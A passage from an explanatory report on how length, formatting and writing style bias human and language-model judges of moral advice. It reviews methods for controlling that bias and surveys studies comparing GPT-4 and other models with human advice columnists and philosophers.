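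Tone can be part of what people want from moral advice. Someone who asks whether to stop a dying parent's treatment may reasonably prefer a kind answer to an equally well-reasoned cold one, and a correction for tone would remove that preference from the ratings. The correction is appropriate for comparing the quality of the reasoning, but not the quality of the advice.

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site, now called Arena, returned its ranking of search tools to the standard Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. A study of moral reasoning should therefore estimate its own style coefficients instead of borrowing them from general conversation.

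In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases in votes it had collected by turning ordinary chats into comparisons. Users favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same organization as the one they had already been talking to. Position is about the safest thing to adjust for, because where an answer appears on the screen has nothing to do with the reasoning in it.

### Rewriting texts in a common style

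Adjustment can account only for features that somebody has measured, and an educated voice is hard to measure. With style normalization, an editor or a language model rewrites all the texts in one style before anyone rates them, so nobody has to measure these features. This works only if the rewriting changes the style without changing the reasons.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) examines a narrower version of the problem, which is how to measure the effect of one feature of a text on a reward model's score. Researchers can have a language model change that feature and compare the scores before and after, but the rewriter changes other things as well. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever it has been told to change.

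The paper's solution is to rewrite the text twice and ignore the original. Suppose an answer about the broken promise contains both a hedge and the misspelling "freind", and we want to know how the hedge affects a reward model's score. The scores below are invented.

| Version | Hedge | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 5.0 |
| Rewrite without the hedge | No | No | 7.0 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite, with the hedge restored | Yes | No | 6.5 |

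Comparing the two rewrites, which both have correct spelling, shows that the hedge lowers the rating by 0.5 points. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a difference of 2.0 points, because it also includes the 1.5 points lost to the original's typos.

To check whether the side effects of rewriting matter in practice, Reber and colleagues rewrote answers in a preference dataset to change their sentiment, then rewrote them again to change it back. The reward model's scores did not return to their original values, though they should have if the rewriting had changed only sentiment.

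The double rewrite provably gives the right answer on average if two conditions hold. First, the rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the change. For example, the rewriter must be as likely to fix typos when it adds a hedge as when it removes one. Second, the side effects must add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. A judge who forgives bad spelling in a modest answer but not in an arrogant one would violate this second condition.

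The first condition is hard to meet for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite to build their pairs, but their published example of a longer answer contains extra advice about jogging and cycling. If a rewriter adds facts when it lengthens a text and deletes them when it shortens one, its side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite and don't cancel out.

A rewriter can also follow its instructions too literally. In one example from Reber and colleagues, a film review says a kind reviewer gave the film a 2 instead of a 1. GPT-4o's positive rewrite called the film the best but kept the score of 2. A moral text could become inconsistent in the same way if a rewriter replaced "probably wrong" with "certainly wrong" and left a serious objection unanswered.

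The effect of adding a feature to texts that lack it may also differ from the effect of removing it from texts that have it. Reber and colleagues estimate these effects separately. For example, giving a student's moral justification GPT-4's vocabulary might raise its rating a lot, while removing that vocabulary from GPT-4's justification might lower its rating only slightly. A study that rewrites texts in only one direction could miss this difference.

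To compare people with models, the rewriter should process both sets of texts. If it rewrote only the students' answers, only those would contain its style and mistakes. Even when it rewrites both, its side effects may depend on the source. A muddled student answer needs more repair than a clear one by GPT-4, so the rewriter might add a logical connection that the student never made. Normalization would then shrink the model's advantage by improving the human reasoning.

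Rewriting can also remove part of an argument, since models tend to use fewer premises when they rewrite one. For example, a rewriter might treat "unless you made a mistake when you first added up her marks" as clutter and cut the only real exception to the verdict. Texts with many caveats would lose the most content this way.

Researchers can check for both errors by having people who don't know the source list the reasons and caveats in each text before and after rewriting. They should discard or repair any text whose list has changed. A plain common style is probably safer than an elegant one, because it gives the rewriter less reason to fill gaps.

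### Telling judges how to judge

An easier control is to leave the texts and scores alone and ask the judge to ignore style. This assumes that the judge can recognize the influence of style and set it aside. Soumik recommends either standardizing formatting or telling judges to disregard it, but none of the nine strategies in the study includes that instruction. Two are meant to make judges more careful.

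In one control, the judge reasons step by step before giving a verdict. The other, a combined method, adds scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. It also runs each comparison in both orders and counts the result as a tie if the verdicts differ.

A good remedy should stop a judge from favoring padded answers without making it undervalue complete ones. The table therefore gives results for both the 50 padded pairs and the 25 truncated pairs. For the padded pairs, a positive score again means the judge preferred the padded answer. For the truncated pairs, the figure is how often the judge preferred the complete answer.

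| Judge | Padded: ordinary prompt | Padded: step by step | Padded: combined | Complete: ordinary prompt | Complete: step by step | Complete: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% | 92% | 96% |
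| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Neither remedy reliably reduced the preference for padding. Step-by-step reasoning made four of the five judges favor padding more, or penalize it less, and left the fifth unchanged. The combined method reduced the preference only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also chose complete answers less reliably. These changes were a net four and three pairs, respectively, so they could be due to chance.

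Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts may lead a judge to see the longer answer as more thorough. The combined method gives the judge a direct reason to do so, because two of its five criteria are completeness and depth. A judge who has to write out an analysis may also find more to mention in the longer text.

Step-by-step reasoning also raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87% on pairs in which the worse answer was designed to look appealing. In one set of comparisons, the combined method raised the model's agreement with human verdicts from 58.0% to 69.5%, even as the model became more favorable to padding. Better agreement with people therefore does not show that a prompt has removed length bias.

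Step-by-step reasoning also weakened the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same scale as the padding scores. The remaining bias was large. Two people, one of them Soumik, chose the markdown version in 57% of verdicts on 30 pairs with the same content, while four of the five judges chose it in 73–97%.

Removing the markdown before judging controls for formatting more reliably. A short moral justification loses little without it, though a list can help readers see that an answer gives four separate reasons.

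Direct instructions may still work for some judges or features, but the evidence from the word budget for book summaries and the warning about appeals to authority is mixed. An instruction for judging moral texts could be tested on the teacher's three answers. If the instruction works, the judge should stop preferring the repetitive answer to the short one but still prefer the answer that mentions the other student.

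### Scoring by rubric

A rubric directs the grader to specific content, which should reduce the effect of style if the criteria cover most of what makes an answer good. Yet in *JudgmentBench*, rubric scores recovered the intended order much less well than choices between answers did (rank correlations of 0.150 and 0.908).

The difference was smaller for individual judgments. The answer intended to be better got the higher rubric score in 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half, while lawyers who compared pairs directly chose it 66.9% of the time. Combining many votes exaggerates the difference, because if most lawyers lean slightly toward the better answer, their pooled votes will put the answers in the right order on nearly every task.

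The rubrics may have done badly partly because length had little influence on their scores, which favored the longer answers only slightly. The answer intended to be better was almost always the longer one, so a grader who simply rewarded length would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly.

When the follow-up reversed the lengths, the lawyers' choices did change with length. Yang and colleagues estimate a win rate of 57% at equal length (confidence interval about 51% to 63%), which is close to the rubrics' 54.2%. The comparison is rough, partly because the follow-up used only pairs that included an excellent answer. Still, length may explain much of the apparent superiority of choices over rubrics.

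The rubrics also had weaknesses. Some tasks had only two or three criteria, and two answers of different intended quality tied on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time. A criterion such as "identifies the student who would lose the scholarship" could produce the same kind of tie, because an answer that mentions the student in passing would meet it as fully as one that explains why the loss matters.

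Deductions can make a rubric penalize longer answers, which have more room for the faults that lose points, such as invented or irrelevant material. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the rank correlation was −0.250, so it tended to put the answers in the wrong order. Better answers earned more points but also lost more through deductions. Ignoring the deductions improved GPT-5.4's results substantially but made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

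Rubrics are also slow. Lawyers took a median of 4.7 minutes to score an answer with a rubric and 1.9 minutes to choose between two answers. Yang and colleagues note that choosing may be faster partly because raters take shortcuts, such as favoring the longer answer. They suggest using a rubric to guide the choice rather than to produce a score. For a moral dilemma, raters could first note which considerations each answer raises and then say which answer reasons better.

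### Choosing a control

When a model's texts are longer and more polished than people's, several of these controls err by shrinking the model's advantage. Length caps and length adjustments can remove reasons that only the model gave, and rewriting can repair weak human arguments. If the advantage disappears under such a control, its cause is still uncertain. If it survives, better reasons become a more likely explanation, provided that the control equalized the presentation.

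| Control | Presentation it removes | Content at risk | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length cap | Large differences in length | Further reasons, exceptions and replies to objections | Short answers to simple dilemmas, with a generous limit |
| Truncation | Length | Whatever comes last, including the conclusion | Testing whether judges notice missing content |
| Length matching | Length, within the selected pairs | Unusually short or long texts, which may also be unusually weak or strong | Large collections in which the two sources overlap in length |
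| Regression adjustment | Measured features such as length, lists and tone | Reasons that go with those features | Many varied texts, reported alongside the unadjusted result |
| Style normalization | Wording, tone and errors | Caveats and fine distinctions; weak arguments may gain reasons | Comparing people with models, after checking the reasons in each text |
| Double rewrite | The rewriter's own side effects | Content that the rewriter adds in one direction and removes in the other | Measuring how one feature, such as a hedge, affects a judge |
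| Plain formatting | Headings, bold text and lists | A visible structure that separates the reasons | Almost any comparison of short justifications |
| Instructions to judges | Varies by judge and feature | Credit for complete answers | Only after testing on padded and truncated pairs |
| Rubric | Some of the effect of length and overall impression | Depth, and good reasons that the criteria leave out | Finding out which considerations an answer includes |

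## How much of the models' advantage remains under controls

Only a few studies of moral advice have used controls like these, and each equalized only some features of the texts. In a study that equalized length alone, the model kept most of its advantage over human writers. The advantage was smaller in a study where the model also imitated the human writer's style, but that study had a different human writer.

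### Advice columns with matched length or style

In *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 answer 50 questions from ten newspaper advice columns, including The Ethicist. In one survey, GPT-4's answers averaged 281 words, compared with 142 for the columnists' answers. In another, the researchers told GPT-4 to use fewer words than the columnist had, and its average fell to 143. About 400 online workers took each survey. Each worker read one question with both answers, without knowing the sources, and said which answer was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful and better overall.

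GPT-4 won on all five questions in both surveys. About 73% of raters thought its answer was better when the lengths matched, and 77–80% did when its answers were twice as long. These percentages are rough calculations from the reported test statistics. In Bradley–Terry terms, equalizing the length removed a fifth to a third of the advantage. This may overstate the effect of length, because GPT-4 wrote new answers for the second survey and may have left out some of its reasons.

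The equal-length comparison is the best evidence that length doesn't explain most of a model's lead in this kind of advice. It is weaker evidence about style, because GPT-4 still wrote in its usual tone and vocabulary. Its largest lead at equal length was for completeness, at about 77%. GPT-4 may have fitted more considerations into the same space, or used general phrases that sound comprehensive.

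Meincke's team also tried to equalize style. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that they gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, told it to write in the first person, and revised the prompt until its answers were similar to his in length and paragraphs. Appiah's answers averaged 343 words and GPT-4's 323. The newspaper published all 20 dilemmas after the model's training ended, so GPT-4 could not have learned Appiah's answers.

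On the seven-point scale of usefulness, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48. The difference is not statistically significant, though the interval leaves room for a modest advantage. When raters had to choose between two answers, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time, which was only just statistically significant. These results are compatible, since people can slightly prefer one of two texts that they would give the same score.

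The preference came mainly from laypeople, who chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time. MBA students chose it 51.3% of the time, and a panel of academics and clergy 55.5%. The panel's figure is very imprecise because only 11 members made these choices. Its confidence interval runs from about 34% to 75%, so the experts could have had a clear preference for either source.

Meincke and colleagues then repeated the blind comparison with 212 new laypeople, who chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time. The result varied widely by dilemma. They fitted a statistical model to the choices of these raters and another group who knew the sources, and estimated from it that GPT-4's share would fall between about 39% and 69% for two-thirds of dilemmas. The study used only 20 dilemmas, so we can't be confident that raters would also prefer GPT-4's advice on a different set.

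For four dilemmas, people became less inclined to choose AI advice once they could read it, with the sources named. In these, Appiah told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. A clear recommendation is part of an answer's content, so this suggests that readers were judging more than the prose.

GPT-4's lead over Appiah was much smaller than its lead over the columnists in Howe's survey, where it scored 73%. Imitating Appiah's style may have removed much of GPT-4's advantage. But Appiah, a professional philosopher, may also be harder to beat than the average columnist, and the two teams asked different raters different questions.

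GPT-4 also imitated Appiah's style imperfectly. In the sample reply it was given, Appiah asks whether a plan is wise or decent and answers, "I fear that it is neither." GPT-4's advice to a man with a secret trust fund warns of a "chasm of mistrust" and raises the question of what else might be "lurking in the shadows". But the sample also shows how Appiah reasons. He consults a scholar and separates a question of tradition from a question of decency, and GPT-4 may have picked up some of those habits.

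### Shorter answers and weaker reasons

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri equalized presentation in the opposite direction, by making a model write more like ordinary people. They collected justifications for 60 scenarios from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. The scenarios included impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway trolley, and personal ones, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop it. New participants read one answer at a time, guessed whether a person or a machine had written it, and said whether they agreed with its verdict and its justification.

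In the personal dilemmas, participants agreed more with davinci-003 than with people. The difference for davinci-002 was about half as large and not statistically significant. The researchers then had a model rewrite davinci-002's answers in simple language, in under 120 characters and with occasional spelling mistakes. A new group of 77 participants agreed with these answers about as often as with the human ones.

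This fits the style explanation, since the preference disappeared along with the polish. But it also fits the view that the model had better reasons, because 120 characters leave little room for them. One of davinci-002's original answers was that it is wrong to kill your son to save the rest of your family, because human life is inherently valuable and nobody should be asked to make such a decision. A 120-character version could hardly include both reasons, so readers may have agreed less because they were given fewer reasons.

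The preference for davinci-002's unedited answers could have been due to chance, so it isn't clear that a preference disappeared. The three sets of texts differed significantly overall, but davinci-003's answers, which nobody shortened, may account for that.

Garcia and colleagues also found that length and typos did not predict agreement. This counts against the idea that readers simply reward long or typo-free texts, though they could still respond to vocabulary or tone. It also gives little support to the explanation that readers valued the reasons in the answers. If they did, and longer answers contained more good reasons, length should have predicted agreement.

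Agreement ratings are also a poor substitute for quality ratings. Half of the agreement score came from the verdict, and davinci-003 was less willing than people to endorse harming someone in the personal dilemmas. Participants may have preferred its verdicts and cared little about its justifications. Both models are several generations old, and Garcia and colleagues warn that newer ones may give different results.

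Landes and colleagues did the reverse by keeping the length the same and changing the reasons. Each piece of advice in their experiments was four sentences long, so they could test whether readers notice missing reasons when the text is no shorter. They could not test whether models outperform people, because GPT-4o wrote all the advice.

In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. One version of the advice gave plausible reasons for taking the higher price. Another made the same recommendation but only restated the situation. A third warned that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated.

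Good reasons changed people's verdicts no more than the restatement did, but the 663 participants rated the advisor highest for quality and trustworthiness after good reasons, lower after no reasons and lowest after absurd ones. Raters may therefore notice that reasons are missing even when this doesn't change their verdicts. However, the reported tests cover all three versions together, so the absurd advice could account for much of the effect.

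### Dilemmas that hide the relevant facts

If style explained the models' whole lead, they should keep it wherever they write in their usual style. Kilov and colleagues had the same six models answer two sets of 12 dilemmas, which allows a rough test of this. One set came from published research, where a scenario usually contains the morally relevant facts and little else. The other set was new and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details. GPT-4o had also removed morally loaded words from the new set that might have indicated which facts mattered.

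With the published dilemmas, raters judged four of the six models significantly better than members of the public at identifying the morally relevant features. The Bradley–Terry estimates put GPT-4o's chance of beating a human answer on this question at 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 53%. With the new dilemmas, Claude's chance fell to 41%. Claude, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model all did significantly worse than the public, and GPT-4o no longer differed significantly from it.

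Claude presumably wrote about as fluently in both sets, so its style can't easily explain why raters preferred its answers to the human ones only in the first. More likely, raters noticed when it picked out less important features. If so, part of the models' lead on standard dilemmas comes from being given the relevant facts, or from having seen those dilemmas in training.

The reversal was limited to some abilities. None of the models did significantly worse than the public at connecting reasons to the features they had identified, or at combining those reasons into a conclusion. The two experiments used different raters and probably different human writers, which could explain some of the reversal. The set of 12 dilemmas was also small.

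For the new dilemmas, Kilov and colleagues also collected answers from professional moral philosophers. Raters from the general public did not judge these answers significantly better than those by non-philosophers on any of the five questions. The non-philosophers may have reasoned just as well, especially since the researchers had picked the best of several answers to each dilemma. But lay raters may also be unable to recognize expert reasoning. In that case, a blind vote by laypeople is a weak test of whether models have better reasons, even if the presentation is equal.

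### Counting considerations

The length correction in *MoReBench* greatly changes the ranking of models. Chiu and colleagues scored 14 models on their thinking traces, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer. A small Qwen3 model came first with 70.3 points, but its traces averaged 3,691 characters, and after the correction it fell to eighth place with 19.0. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from tenth place, with 50.9 points, to first, with 40.0, because its traces averaged only 1,272 characters.

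The correction divides scores by length, so a model with perfect traces of 3,000 characters would get only 33 points. That is less than the corrected score of Claude Opus 4.1, which earned about half of the available points. The corrected score rewards concise reasoning and doesn't estimate how the models would compare at equal length.

*MoReBench* also compares the models with people. The models' traces averaged 55.0 points, about the same as the experts' texts, which scored 53 for one verdict and 55 for the opposite one. The experts' texts were about 500 words long. If that is about 3,000 characters, correcting for length would reduce their score to about 18, compared with an average of 22.8 for the models. Neither comparison shows a large gap. However, the experts covered only 30 dilemmas and had to defend a verdict that the researchers had assigned.

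Zhu and Lazar came closer to removing the prose by having models list criteria for judging an answer, as the experts had done, instead of scoring the models' essays. The lists by three leading models covered 84–89% of the content of the experts' lists, but the same models' essays scored only 68–72 points under the experts' criteria. An essay can omit considerations that its writer could have named, so a low score doesn't establish that the writer was unaware of them.

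Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in an expert's. But nearly 60% of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom, the framing of the dilemma or the limits of one's knowledge. Many of these required a balanced description of the dilemma or a clear link between the reasoning and the conclusion. The totals for points about consequences, duties, rights and roles were much closer, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the experts.

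On this evidence, models can name about as many moral considerations as people with training in philosophy, so their high ratings may not be due to style alone. However, language models did the matching and labelling, and they may recognize a point more easily when another model has phrased it. A list of considerations also doesn't show whether its writer could weigh them well in a particular case.

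### How the results compare

The table gives the advantage of the models' texts over the human ones, where the researchers measured it. Percentages are the predicted or actual shares of choices in favor of the model's text.

| Study | What changed | Raters | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | Equal length | About 400 online workers per survey | About 77–80% | About 73% |
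| Meincke and colleagues | Similar length and partly imitated style | Laypeople, MBA students and experts | Not measured | 57%, then 53.7% with new laypeople; usefulness scores tied |
| Garcia and colleagues | Shorter, simpler answers with typos | 77 people per set of texts | Slight and not significant in personal dilemmas | None detected |
| Landes and colleagues | Different reasons at equal length | 663 people | No human texts | No human texts; good reasons got the highest ratings |
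| Kilov and colleagues | Relevant facts harder to find; style not equalized | 590 and 586 people | GPT-4o 58%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53% | GPT-4o not significantly different, Claude 41% |
| *MoReBench* | Score divided by length | A language-model judge | Models 55, experts 53–55 | Models about 23, experts about 18 |

Only Howe and colleagues started with a clear advantage for the models and then equalized length. Their result makes length an unlikely explanation for most of the lead. No study in the table does the same for style. Meincke and colleagues did not have raters compare Appiah's answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones, so we don't know how large the lead would have been without the imitation.

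### An experiment that crosses reasons and style

The missing experiment would present the same reasons in more than one style. Kilov and colleagues suggest having models rephrase human answers, or people rephrase the models'. Doing both would produce the four kinds of justification described earlier. Justifications that keep their original style should also be rewritten, in that same style, and researchers should check all four kinds for added or lost reasons.

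The human and model answers should reach the same verdict on each dilemma. Otherwise, raters could prefer an answer because they agree with its conclusion, as may have happened with davinci-003. The human writers should include professional philosophers as well as laypeople, and all of them should have enough time to think. Researchers should select human and model answers by the same rule. Half of the dilemmas could state the relevant facts plainly and half could make them harder to find, to test whether the models' reasons still receive higher ratings in the harder half.

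If the effect of style varied between dilemmas as much as the preference for GPT-4 did in Meincke's study, 20 dilemmas would leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points, however many raters took part. With 100 dilemmas, the margin would be about three points.

Raters should not know that a machine wrote any of the texts. When Meincke and colleagues named the sources, GPT-4's share of choices fell from 53.7% to 46.8%. Landes and colleagues found no such effect on ratings of the advice's quality, but participants considered a human philosopher more reliable than ChatGPT when both gave the same advice.

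Even when the source is hidden, raters' guesses about it may affect their ratings. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, clinicians rated psychological advice from GPT-4 and from experts in a Swedish newspaper column. The clinicians could not tell which was which, but they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. Researchers should therefore ask raters at the end who they think wrote each text, and check whether style changes affected ratings by changing those guesses.

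Ethics experts should rate the texts alongside laypeople, and there should be many more of them than the 11 who chose between answers in Meincke's study. Some raters should score one text at a time and others should compare pairs, because people may discount differences in wording when they see two texts side by side.

If the models have better reasons, both experts and laypeople should rate those reasons higher in both styles. If only style matters, the models' advantage should disappear when both sets of reasons are written in the same style. Both effects could also be present, in which case the experiment would show how large each one is.

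Even if raters prefer the model's style, presentation may still be part of a good justification. Researchers could test this by asking raters to list the reasons in each text and find a flaw planted in some of the texts. Some of the increase in ratings would be deserved if the style also helped raters do these tasks, but raters would be rewarding polish if it didn't help them find the flaw.

The benefit of clear presentation might also depend on the quality of the reasons. Suppose the model's reasons add 0.1 to a text's Bradley–Terry strength when the style is human, and the model's style adds 0.1 when the reasons are human, but the two together add 0.4. Half of the advantage then comes from the combination. This could happen if readers appreciate good reasons only when they are clearly worded. Comparing only the original texts would not reveal this effect.
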